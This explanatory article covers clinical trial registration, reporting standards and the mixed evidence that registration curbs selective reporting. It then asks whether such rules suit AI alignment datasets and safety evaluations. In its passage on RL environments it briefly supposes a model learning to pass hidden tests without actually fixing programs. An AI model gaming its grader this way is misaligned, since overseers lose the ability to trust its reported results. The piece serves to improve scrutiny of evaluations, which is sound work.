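# Would trial-style registration and reporting standards improve alignment datasets and evaluations?

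## What do registration and reporting standards do in medicine?

Clinical trial registration means entering a medical study in a public database before it begins. Reporting standards are rules on what researchers must disclose once it ends. Medical journals, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Congress built most of the present system in the few years after 2004, because published trials had turned out to give a more favourable picture than the full set of trials that researchers had run. The evidence in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, consists of the datasets on which developers train their models' behaviour and the tests they run to see whether a model is safe. Developers largely decide for themselves what to disclose about either. Whether medicine's rules would make that evidence more trustworthy depends on what the rules do in medicine,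 where they do several different things that are easy to confuse.

### Reporting by result

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and then measure what happens. Each thing they measure is an outcome, such as deaths, blood pressure or the score on a depression questionnaire. The US regulation on trial reporting, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016), defines the primary outcome as the most important one in the study's written plan, the protocol. It is usually also the one used to calculate how many patients the trial needs.

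Selective reporting means choosing which results to report, or how to report them, according to how they came out. *Guidance to detect, evaluate and prevent the problem of selective reporting* (Dwan, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) defines the bias by this dependence on results. A team that drops an outcome because the drug did badly has biased the evidence, while a team that drops it because a scanner broke has written an incomplete report but hasn't reported selectively.

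Publication bias occurs when whole studies stay unpublished because of their results. In *Clinical trial registration*, a joint editorial for eleven medical journals, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2004) acknowledged that editors contribute to it. They wrote that researchers and editors are most interested in trials that show a large effect, or that show a new treatment to be as good as an old one. Both groups are less interested in trials in which the new treatment does worse, and even less in inconclusive ones. Results that threaten someone's financial interests are particularly likely to stay out of public view.

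Outcome switching occurs when a published study reports a different main outcome from the one the researchers named in advance. A literature review, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, lists the ways this can happen. Researchers may demote the planned primary outcome to secondary or omit it, and may promote a secondary outcome in its place. Other switches are harder to spot because the label stays the same. For example, researchers may plan to measure an outcome at 24 hours but report the measurement at one hour, or they may change the threshold at which a patient counts as having responded.

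Published trials often depart from their protocols. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, cite two comparisons of published trials with their protocols. One found that primary outcomes differed in 40% of trials, and the other found that 62% of trials had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. Statistically significant outcomes were about three times as likely as other outcomes to be published. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a narrative review, describes a comparison of drug trials as reviewed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with their published versions, in which 9 of 99 conclusions had changed, all in favour of the new drug.

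Such omissions can harm patients. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) gives the example of the anti-inflammatory drug rofecoxib. Evidence linked it to heart attacks as early as 2000, but the main trial publication left out findings on cardiovascular safety, and the drug stayed on the market until 2004.

### How chance supplies a good result

A researcher need not falsify anything to find a favourable number. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if a difference at least that large would turn up no more than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of (correctly) finding no effect. With *k* independent outcomes, the chance that all of them come out negative is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance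 of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

1 − 0.95^*k*

If a drug does nothing and each outcome is tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 5% for one outcome, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty, assuming the outcomes are independent. A team that measures twenty outcomes and calls the best one its main outcome is therefore more likely than not to report a "significant" effect that isn't real.

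Outcomes in real trials are seldom independent. Blood pressure readings at six and twelve months, for example, tend to move together, and this overlap lowers the chance of at least one false positive towards 5%. Also, most tests count differences in either direction, so about half of the false positives make the drug look harmful. A sponsor looking only for good news among twenty independent outcomes has a chance of 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%, of finding a false positive that favours the drug, which is still far above the error rate a reader would assume. Five outcomes, measured at two time points and analysed in two ways, already make twenty tests, though these would overlap a good deal.

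Selective reporting also distorts the literature as a whole. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* points out that if every trial reported every outcome, the overall share of false positives would match the rate the tests are designed to allow. Suppose researchers run 100 tests on useless treatments and get the expected 5 false positives. If they publish all 5 but only a third of the 95 null results, readers see 5 successes among roughly 37 results, or 14%, even though every published number is accurate.

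### What each instrument fixes

Van der Steen, ter Riet and colleagues (2019) argue in *Causes of reporting bias* that reporting bias needs both a motive and the means. The motive is a preference for certain findings, and the means are loose study designs and freedom in writing up the results. Removing either should stop the bias. They acknowledge that evidence for this framework is limited so far, but it is useful for understanding medicine's rules. Those rules mostly leave motives alone, such as a company's strong wish to sell the depression drug it is testing, and remove the means one at a time.

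Registration is a public, dated entry that records a study's existence and what it will measure; outside medicine, researchers call it pre-registration. It stops a company from hiding a failed trial or picking the main outcome afterwards. This protection depends mostly on the date. Prospective registration comes before the first participant enrols. Retrospective registration comes later, possibly so late that the company can register whichever outcome succeeded. *Clinical Trials*, the current rule of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), gives the purposes of registration as preventing selective reporting and needless duplication, telling patients which trials they might join, and showing ethics boards what similar work exists. It adds that an entry made when the article is submitted to a journal serves none of these purposes.

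The company has now committed to a depression score at 18 weeks, but after seeing the data it can still choose whose scores to count. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the treatment as planned. If the patients who felt worse stopped taking the pills, the per-protocol analysis will make the drug look better than it is. An analysis plan removes this choice by fixing in advance how the researchers will process, test and interpret the data. Some journals go further and offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal provisionally accepts the article before anyone knows the results.

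Mandatory posting of results addresses the problem that a company can plan a trial perfectly and then publish nothing. Once a trial ends, sponsors must post its results, whether or not the trial succeeded or a journal wants the paper. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, sponsors fill in standard tables without adding discussion or conclusions, as *About the Results Database* explains. This leaves them little room to make the results sound better than they are.

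The last standard is the reporting guideline, a list of items that every report of a given kind of study should contain. It is meant to prevent papers from leaving out details that readers need to judge the result, such as how the researchers allocated patients or how many dropped out. CONSORT is the guideline for randomised trials, and how much such checklists improve papers is a separate empirical question. A guideline doesn't commit researchers to any choices in advance, but it can direct readers to the registry entry, which does. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* lists the registry's name, the trial's number and the date of registration among the items to report, so that readers can find the original entry and compare it with the paper. This helps only if somebody makes the comparison, and registration's actual effect on reporting is less certain than the reasoning behind it.

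### How the rules came about

In 2004 registration was largely voluntary and registries held only a small proportion of trials. That September the journal editors announced that their journals, among them *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial only if its researchers had registered it at or before the start of enrolment. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. Phase I trials, the early studies of toxicity and of how the body handles a drug, were exempt. The editors accepted any registry that was non-profit, searchable, free to the public, open to all registrants and able to check its entries, but they knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

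De Angelis and colleagues expected sponsors to complain about bureaucratic delay and about rivals reading their research plans. They asserted that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks, but gave no figures for either.

By the following May the editors had found that some drug companies were entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, which US law already required (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Update on Trials Registration*). The editors adopted WHO's 20-item minimum for registration and announced that they would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. They deliberately left each editor to judge exploratory studies of how a disease works case by case, because compulsory registration might slow innovation in them. In a later editorial with the same main title as the first, *Clinical trial registration*, they adopted WHO's broader definition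 of a trial for studies that began enrolling in July 2008 or later. The current rule covers any study that assigns people to a health-related intervention and measures a health outcome, including how the body absorbs a drug.

WHO's contribution was to connect the registries. A ministerial summit in Mexico City in November 2004 called for a single point of access to the world's trial registries, and WHO established its International Clinical Trials Registry Platform in August 2005. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2024) describes the platform as a collection point that periodically takes in a standard set of data from accredited registries. Trials are not registered on the platform itself.

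Journal editors can't enforce their rules on a company that never submits a paper, but Congress can require companies to report results, and it did so in 2007. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, applies to controlled trials of FDA-regulated drugs beyond phase I and to most comparable trials of medical devices. Sponsors must register within 21 days after the first patient enrols, which is slightly laxer than the editors' rule, and must submit results within a year of completion. Completion means the last collection of data for the primary outcome, even if the trial stopped early, so sponsors can't avoid reporting by abandoning a trial. They can delay results while they seek approval for a product. Under the eCFR, the delay for a product not yet on the market generally ends two years after the sponsor certifies that the trial qualifies.

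The statute allows sponsors to change a trial's outcomes but makes the changes visible. The registry must preserve every earlier version of the entry and link the results table to the history of the registered outcomes. If a sponsor fails to report, a public notice is added to the trial's entry, and federal health agencies must withhold remaining grant money until they verify that the information has been submitted. Even so, the FDA (2026) found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them.

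The 2016 regulation also requires sponsors to submit the protocol and the analysis plan, with dates on the covers and trade secrets blacked out. Both are due with the results, so an outsider may not see the analysis plan until the trial is over and has to rely on its date to tell when it was written.

Congress allowed more secrecy for devices. If a device has never been on the market, the registry normally withholds the trial's entry until the FDA clears or approves the device, unless the sponsor asks for earlier posting. This resembles a sealed registration, in which researchers deposit a plan with a dated proof of its content and keep it confidential until an agreed time. The ICMJE's journal editors do not accept delayed posting, so a sponsor that wants to publish in their journals has to opt out of what the ICMJE calls the "lock box".

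### What a registry entry contains

The minimum registry entry for a trial now has 24 items. WHO's *The Trial Registration Data Set (TRDS) has been expanded* (2017) added the last four: ethics review, completion date, summary results and a statement on sharing patient-level data.

| What the items establish | Items |
|---|---|
| Which study this is | Registry and trial number; date of registration; other identifying numbers; public title; scientific title |
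| Who answers for it | Sources of money or materials; primary sponsor; secondary sponsors; contact for the public; contact for scientists |
| What the researchers will do | Condition studied; interventions, including the comparison; criteria for including and excluding participants; study type; sample size; countries of recruitment |
| What they will measure | Primary outcome; key secondary outcomes |
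| How far it has got | Date of first enrolment; recruitment status; completion date |
| Oversight and findings | Ethics review; summary results; plan for sharing patient-level data |

WHO asks that the entry for the primary outcome give the outcome's name, the method of measurement and the time of measurement. Its example is depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after the end of treatment. If the entry left out the method or the time, researchers could try several questionnaires or report whichever week looked best. WHO also says most trials should have only one primary outcome, which keeps *k* at 1 for the most important result.

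None of the 24 fields requires researchers to say in advance how they will analyse the data. Researchers can fill in every field without committing to either intention-to-treat or per-protocol analysis, so the analysis plan has to be a separate document.

### The counterparts in AI alignment

After a language model has learned from a very large body of text, developers train it further to shape how it behaves. In this later training they use preference data, which are judgments by people or models about which of several AI outputs is better. For example, an annotator might read two replies to a question about chest pain, one urging the user to call a doctor and one guessing at a diagnosis, and mark the first as better. A team could collect these judgments under several sets of annotator instructions but report only the set that produced the best-behaved model.

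An RL environment is a set of tasks with an automatic or human grader, used to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. For example, the tasks might be to repair faulty programs, with a grader that runs hidden tests on each attempted repair. The environment's makers could report the tasks on which scores rose and leave out those on which the model had learned to pass the tests without fixing the program.

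A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or resists misuse. For example, a tester might send a model several hundred requests for help with serious crimes and count the refusals. The developer would typically report the figure in a system card, a document released with the model that describes it and gives its evaluation results. The figure applies only to the configuration tested, which consists of the model version, prompt, tools, sampling settings (which control the randomness of the replies), number of attempts allowed and scoring rule. A developer could run the test under twenty configurations and report only the most reassuring result.

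## Does registering trials reduce selective reporting?

Nearly a decade after the journal editors' rule took effect, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys (2014) called the argument for registering research good, but wrote that "there is no evidence that registration really works". Most of the evidence has appeared since then, and it is mixed.

The cleanest test would be to require a random half of research teams to register their trials, then compare what the two halves publish. Researchers have instead compared registered trials with unregistered ones, or older trials with newer ones. If registration stops teams from choosing which outcomes to report based on their results, registered trials should report fewer benefits, smaller effects and fewer results that only just reach statistical significance. But teams that register may also be better funded or more careful, which could produce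 the same pattern even if registration had no effect.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

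Kaplan and Irvin included only trials costing more than $500,000 a year because nearly all trials of that size are published, so unpublished failures can't explain much of the gap. They suspected that the earlier teams had measured several outcomes and reported the best one, and they checked the later trials for signs of this. Twelve of the 25 had found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

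This is good evidence that the later teams could have reported selectively, but it doesn't show that the earlier teams did. The count of 12 also isn't adjusted for the number of outcomes each trial measured, so some of those benefits may be due to chance.

A bigger difficulty is that no trial published before 2000 was registered beforehand and every trial published later was, so the data contain no unregistered later trials for comparison. Anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same figures. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Routine heart care had also improved, which left new treatments less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that later trials more often tested new drugs against existing treatments, because about 60% of trials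 used a placebo in both periods.

Kaplan and Irvin also counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication, which is a much looser standard than prospective registration. ClinicalTrials.gov opened around 2000, and funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before then. Two of those 18 published their main results in 2000, so their entries can hardly have preceded the first patient. A late entry can still constrain a team if nobody has yet seen the results, but for many of these trials registration cannot have fixed the outcome before enrolment. Kaplan and Irvin wrote that their design does not support a causal conclusion.

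### Trials from the same period

It is fairer to compare registered trials with unregistered ones that tested the same treatment at about the same time. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, using 322 trials from 67 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials on one question. All the trials came from systematic reviews of medical evidence produced by the organisation Cochrane. Only 74 were registered prospectively.

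Dechartres and colleagues compared trials with and without prospective registration using odds ratios. Suppose 20 of 100 treated patients have a heart attack, against 25 of 100 patients on placebo. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the treated group and 25 to 75, or 0.33, in the placebo group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.75, and the further this falls below 1, the better the treatment looks. Dechartres and colleagues divided the odds ratio in trials without prospective registration by the odds ratio in trials with it. A result below 1 means that the trials without prospective registration made treatments look better.

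The result was 0.81. If prospectively registered trials of a drug gave an odds ratio of 0.75, those that weren't prospectively registered would typically give about 0.61, so a 25% cut in the odds of a heart attack would become a 39% cut. That difference would matter to a doctor choosing a treatment. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

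Three other ways of dividing the trials gave similar ratios, between 0.84 and 0.86, and each of those intervals also included 1. The four analyses reused many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 32 of the 67 meta-analyses contained both kinds of trial needed for the main comparison. After seeing that the main result narrowly missed statistical significance, Dechartres and colleagues declined to add more trials because they would then have been basing the decision on their results.

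There were also too few trials to adjust for size, funding or quality. The typical prospectively registered trial had 242 participants, compared with 87 for the typical unregistered one. Small trials tend to report larger effects whether or not they are registered.

*Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012 across all areas of medicine. The sample was large enough to adjust for other differences between registered and unregistered trials. Of the unregistered trials, 60.9% reported a positive result on the primary outcome, compared with 52.1% of the registered ones. After adjustment for sample size, funding, type of treatment and several design features, registered trials were 13% less likely to report a positive result (risk ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).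 Although the interval excludes 1, the paper calls the association marginal and concludes that there was "little evidence of a difference".

The breakdown by timing is more informative than the overall figure. If registration works by committing researchers before they have data, prospective registration should be associated with fewer positive results than retrospective registration. The risk ratios were almost identical, at 0.87 for prospective and 0.88 for retrospective. The estimates are imprecise, and some retrospective entries may still have preceded the results. Even so, this is the pattern one would expect if teams that register, whether early or late, also tend to report more modest findings.

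Trials of cancer drugs showed no sign that registration helped. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, examined 137 reports on 25 cancer drugs that the FDA newly approved between 2000 and 2005. The results favoured the new drug in 67% of reports from registered trials and 53% of reports from unregistered ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if registration reduced selective reporting, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and it shrank after adjustment for sample size and other features.

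Every drug in the sample had won approval, so the sample excluded the failures that companies would have most reason to hide. It was also too small to detect a gap like the one Odutayo and colleagues found, since Rasmussen and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall from 75% to 50%. Registered trials looked more favourable to the drug than unregistered ones when Rasmussen and colleagues counted only entries made at least two years before publication, and less favourable when they counted any entry, but neither difference was significant. They suggested that companies might have registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

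*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* compared registered and unregistered acupuncture trials, 169 in all, and also found little difference. Primary outcomes were significant in 52.7% of registered trials and 55.9% of unregistered ones.

### Exercise after knee surgery and for back pain

The largest contrast in recent work concerns exercise after knee replacement. In *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, Grønfeldt, Husted and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 trials with 9,396 participants. The trials used different scales for pain and movement, so the reviewers expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

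| Registration | Trials in the review | Trials in the pooled estimate | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective | 13 | 9 | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) |
| Retrospective | 33 | 25 | 0.67 (0.22 to 1.11) |
| None | 48 | 36 | 0.59 (0.32 to 0.86) |

In the table, exercise has almost no effect in prospectively registered trials and a fair amount of benefit in the others, but this difference is more uncertain than the table suggests. When Grønfeldt and colleagues compared the groups directly, adjusting for patients' baseline scores, the estimated effect was 0.53 higher in retrospectively registered trials and 0.37 higher in unregistered trials than in prospectively registered ones, and both intervals included zero.

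The groups also differed in other ways besides registration. The prospectively registered trials were larger, with a median of 105 participants against 60 for retrospectively registered trials and 49 for unregistered ones. More than half of them ran at several centres, against about a tenth of the unregistered ones. Grønfeldt and colleagues judged 5 of the 13 prospectively registered trials to be at high risk of bias, against 39 of the 48 unregistered trials. The prospectively registered trials also followed patients for longer, typically 180 days rather than 60 or 70. If the benefit of exercise fades as everyone recovers from surgery, the longer follow-up alone would make their effects smaller.

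Only four of the 13 teams registered a single primary outcome and then reported it unchanged, which is another reason to doubt that the registry entries produced the low figure. The reviewers' method may have partly compensated for this, because where an entry named one primary outcome, they used it even if the published article stressed another. For 30 of the 48 unregistered trials, they had to use whichever outcome the article emphasised or listed first. Part of the gap may therefore arise because a registry lets a careful reader recover the outcome that the team had planned to report.

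A larger set of exercise trials, for chronic low back pain, did not show this gap. Silva, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many randomized trials in a large systematic review were not registered*, studied 361 trials, 84 of them prospectively registered. On a 100-point scale, exercise reduced pain by 13.1 points more than no treatment in registered trials, whether registered prospectively or retrospectively, and by 14.0 points more in unregistered ones. The registered trials had a lower risk of bias and fuller reports, so registration was again associated with better research, but this time not with much smaller effects.

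Some of the same researchers had earlier found slightly larger pain relief in unregistered back-pain trials, but that sample included older trials. After Silva and colleagues left out trials that began before July 2005, when the journal editors' rule started to apply, and added 137 new ones, the difference disappeared. They suggested that older trials, which are more often unregistered, may report larger effects because treatments look most effective when they are new. This could also explain part of the drop in successful heart trials after 2000.

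### Results that only just reach significance

Comparing average effects is limited because nobody knows how large the true effects are. Researchers can instead look for signs of selection in the test statistics. They can convert most test results into a z-score, which measures how far a finding lies from zero in units of its own uncertainty. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold. True effects vary in size, so there is no natural reason for many more results to land at 1.97 than at 1.95. A sudden jump just above the threshold suggests that researchers withheld results that fell short, or that they p-hacked, meaning they tried different analyses and reported those that reached significance.

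Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, applied this test to 4,810 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. About three-quarters of the teams had registered on or before the day the trial began, and the rest had registered late. For primary outcomes, the late group showed a clear jump at the 5% threshold and the early group showed none. Secondary outcomes, which seldom affect a drug's approval, showed no jump in either group. This pattern fits the idea that selection happens where there is something to gain from it.

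Here too, trials registered early differed in other ways from those registered late. For example, they more often had an independent committee monitoring the data and kept patients unaware of which treatment they were getting. Decker and Ottaviani adjusted for such features and also compared trials run by the same sponsor, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in honesty between companies. The contrast remained, but it could still come from differences among a company's own trials, if the company registers its most important trials promptly and its minor ones late.

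The sample is also a small and unusually transparent share of the eligible trials on the registry. Only 9.5% had posted a result precise enough to use, and most had posted no results at all. Decker and Ottaviani expected p-hacking to be worse among the missing trials but could not test this.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors, so differences between the drugs can't explain why results varied by sponsor. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial. Unpublished trials accounted for an important part of this advantage, and Oostrom concluded that pre-registration "may be effective in overcoming this bias".

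Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015) compared publication bias in medical journals before and after the journals began requiring registration. Decker and Ottaviani report that the study found no evidence of any effect. Because the rule applied to every team, the before-and-after comparison avoids comparing conscientious teams with careless ones. But many teams ignored the rule or complied late, so a real benefit among those that complied could have been too diluted to detect.

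### Economics and the analysis plan

Economists have run many randomised trials in recent decades, on subjects such as schooling and credit, and the American Economic Association (AEA) opened a registry for them in 2013. Entries can be quite general. Researchers may attach a full analysis plan but don't have to, so the entry and the plan can be examined separately.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that pre-registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Both appeared lower when the pre-registration came with an analysis plan.

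In a working-paper version, Brodeur and colleagues (2022) describe a caliper test, which measures what share of the results close to the significance threshold are statistically significant. With no selection, this share should be about the same for pre-registered trials and others. The share was less than 2 percentage points lower for pre-registered trials, a difference that could easily be chance. Among pre-registered trials, however, those with an analysis plan had a share about 10 percentage points lower than those without one. Four of the five versions of this estimate were statistically significant.

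A second method estimates how many times more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean that neither journals nor authors favored significant results.

| Group of economics trials | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not pre-registered | 1.67 |
| Pre-registered, with or without a plan | 1.65 |
| Pre-registered, without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
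| Pre-registered, with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

Brodeur and colleagues favour the explanation that registration alone commits researchers to very little. An economist who registers a trial of school meals and their effect on "learning" can still measure learning by test scores, attendance or grades, for all pupils or only for girls, with or without adjustment for family income. An analysis plan rules out these choices if it is specific enough. Pre-registration did have a visible effect on how much articles reported. Counting those with and without plans together, pre-registered articles reported about 59 test statistics each, compared with 48 in the others. This is consistent with authors feeling bound to report more of what they had said they would measure.

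Economists choose whether to write plans, though, and those who do may be the least inclined to p-hack anyway. The comparison also rests on a fairly small group, with 1,164 test statistics near the threshold. Brodeur and colleagues counted any attached document as a complete plan, however vague, which probably makes plans look less useful than good ones are. They also accepted any entry made before the trial ended. Requiring an entry before the trial began left only 29 articles, and these still showed a bump at the threshold. Finally, economics trials had relatively little p-hacking to remove. For economic research using non-experimental data, an earlier study using the same method had estimated a publication ratio as high as 4.72.

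The economics result seems to conflict with the drug trials, where Decker and Ottaviani found a difference even though full analysis plans are rare on ClinicalTrials.gov. This may be because a drug trial's entry has to name a primary outcome, which regulators and doctors care about most, while an economics article may report fifty results without singling any out. Naming a primary outcome in advance would then remove much of the freedom to report selectively in a drug trial, but little of it in an economics article. No study has tested this explanation directly.

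### Registered reports in psychology

Psychologists have gone furthest in having journals accept studies before the results exist. Under this format, called a registered report, a disappointing finding doesn't jeopardize publication, so researchers have less motive to report selectively, as well as less opportunity.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. It is hard to believe that psychologists actually find support 96% of the time, because nearly all their hypotheses would have to be true and nearly all their studies large enough to show it.

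It is less clear how much of the 52-point gap comes from the format. Researchers may prefer registered reports for testing ideas they doubt, such as a famous finding they suspect is wrong. Those studies would produce more negative results in any format.

Ordinary pre-registration in psychology looks much weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related studies that weren't pre-registered. The pre-registered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. They had larger samples, and their researchers had more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Larger samples make real effects easier to detect, so they could have raised the number of true positive results while pre-registration lowered the number of false ones, and a count of positive results can't separate these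 two changes.

The two psychology studies used different samples and methods, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. One would expect such a contrast if much of the bias arises when authors and editors decide what is worth publishing, because a plan on its own does not change that decision.

### What can be said about cause

Researchers have defined "registered" very differently, which might explain part of the disagreement. The table is ordered from the loosest definition to the strictest.

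| Study | Latest entry that counted as registered in advance | Registered work compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin | Any time before publication | Far fewer benefits, but all from a later period |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | The calendar year before first publication | No clear difference |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Before the trial ended | No difference without an analysis plan |
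| Dechartres and colleagues | Within a month of the start | Smaller effects, though possibly by chance |
| Odutayo and colleagues | Within a month of the start | Slightly fewer positive results, early or late |
| Silva and colleagues | The calendar month of first enrolment | No difference in effects |
| Grønfeldt and colleagues | Before first enrolment | Much smaller effects, in larger and better trials |
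| Decker and Ottaviani | The day the trial started | No jump at the significance threshold |

Strictness doesn't sort the findings. Studies with loose definitions disagree with one another, and so do studies with strict ones.

None of these researchers could assign registration at random, which biases their comparisons in both directions. Small, poorly designed trials are less likely to be registered prospectively and more likely to report exaggerated effects, which makes registration look more effective than it is. Industry funding makes registration look less effective, because companies comply with registration rules more often than universities do and also report favourable results more often. Odutayo and colleagues found tentative evidence of this. In their sample, registered trials reported fewer positive results only among trials without industry funding, but this difference between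 funding groups did not hold up in every version of the analysis.

Most of these comparisons also cover only published work, so they miss one of the main purposes of registration, which is to reveal the trials that nobody published. Suppose a company registers ten trials of an antidepressant and publishes only the four that succeeded. Those four will look as favourable as any unregistered trials, and a comparison of published articles will show no effect of registration. Yet anyone who searches the registry can see that six trials are missing, which was impossible before trials were registered. Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that registries should require full results as well as an entry.

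The evidence therefore doesn't establish that registering a study makes its report more honest. The best evidence for a causal effect comes from Decker and Ottaviani, who compared trials within the same company, and from Oostrom, who compared trials of the same drugs. Both studies concern drug trials, where the registry entry names a specific outcome and a great deal of money depends on it. The evidence that an entry alone achieves little comes mainly from economics and psychology, where entries often leave most of the choices open.

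The economics result is probably the most relevant to AI evaluations. A developer who registers only that it will test whether a model refuses dangerous requests has committed to about as little as the economist who registers only a plan to study learning. The developer could still choose the configuration after seeing the first results. The evidence that detailed plans work better is still observational. A journal or funder that already requires registration could improve that evidence fairly easily by asking a random half of its applicants for a full analysis plan and comparing what the two halves later report.

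## Why do registered trials still report selectively?

A registry entry lets other people notice selective reporting, but it can't prevent it. They can notice it only if the researchers register before they have data, name a specific outcome and eventually publish their results, and if somebody compares the entry with the paper. Trials often fail at one or more of these steps, which may be why the measured effects of registration are mixed.

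### Late entries and false claims

*The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, follows the ICMJE's rule on prospective registration. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined 239 trials submitted between 2019 and 2023 that did not meet that rule. From 2021, the journal asked authors on its submission form whether they had registered prospectively. Of the 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes.

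Some of these answers were probably honest mistakes. The form didn't define prospective registration, and some researchers believe that approval from an ethics board counts. Other researchers may have relied on the 21-day grace period in US law, but that can't explain many of the late registrations. Among late-registered trials submitted between 2019 and 2021, the median delay was 193 days, and only about one in ten was less than 19 days late.

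Authors whose trials broke the rule could usually publish elsewhere. Blanco and colleagues traced 176 improperly registered trials from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 146 were registered late, 23 were not registered, and 7 were in registries that the ICMJE doesn't accept. Journals later published 155 of the 176, typically a year after their submission to *The BMJ*. One appeared in *The BMJ* itself, whose editors accepted that an incorrect email address had delayed registration by a few days.

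Of the 155 published trials, 96 (62%) appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the articles acknowledged the registration problem. Another 10 gave the dates of registration and first enrolment, so a careful reader could work it out, and the remaining 121 did neither. The ICMJE has no mechanism for checking whether journals follow its recommendations. It used to list the journals that said they did, but dropped the list in 2025 over doubts about its accuracy.

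These figures come from trials that one journal's editors had already flagged, so they don't show how common late registration is overall. For *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024), Shang, Yang and colleagues checked a broader sample of 362 trials published in 12 gastroenterology and liver journals between 2017 and 2021. They found that 249 (69%) had been registered prospectively. Ten of the journals required registration, yet the team could find no registry entry for 41 of the 282 trials from those journals. In an earlier study, *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (2015), Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder checked five psychiatry journals that required prospective registration. They found that 61 of 160 registered trials had been registered late, about half of them by a year or more.

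Even a reader who checks the registry may not notice that a trial was registered late. Blanco and colleagues took each trial's enrolment date from the submitted manuscript instead of the registry, because other researchers had found that authors sometimes change the start date in the registry to make a late registration look prospective.

### Outcomes that change after registration

Teams that register on time may still report something other than what they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) is a meta-analysis of 89 articles, nearly all about medical research, that compared published studies with their registrations or protocols. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and that 50% to 75% have at least one in a secondary outcome. Those ranges are for the average, and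 results varied widely between articles. A new check of a batch of trials could be expected to find primary outcome discrepancies in anywhere from 10% to 68% of them.

A trial's published primary outcome can differ greatly from the registered one. In one example from the meta-analysis, researchers testing an ultrasound treatment for tremor registered the severity of complications as their primary outcome, but their paper gave it as the improvement in patients' hand tremor after three months. In another, the registered outcome was visual acuity at six months, and the published one was the share of patients who became short-sighted within three years.

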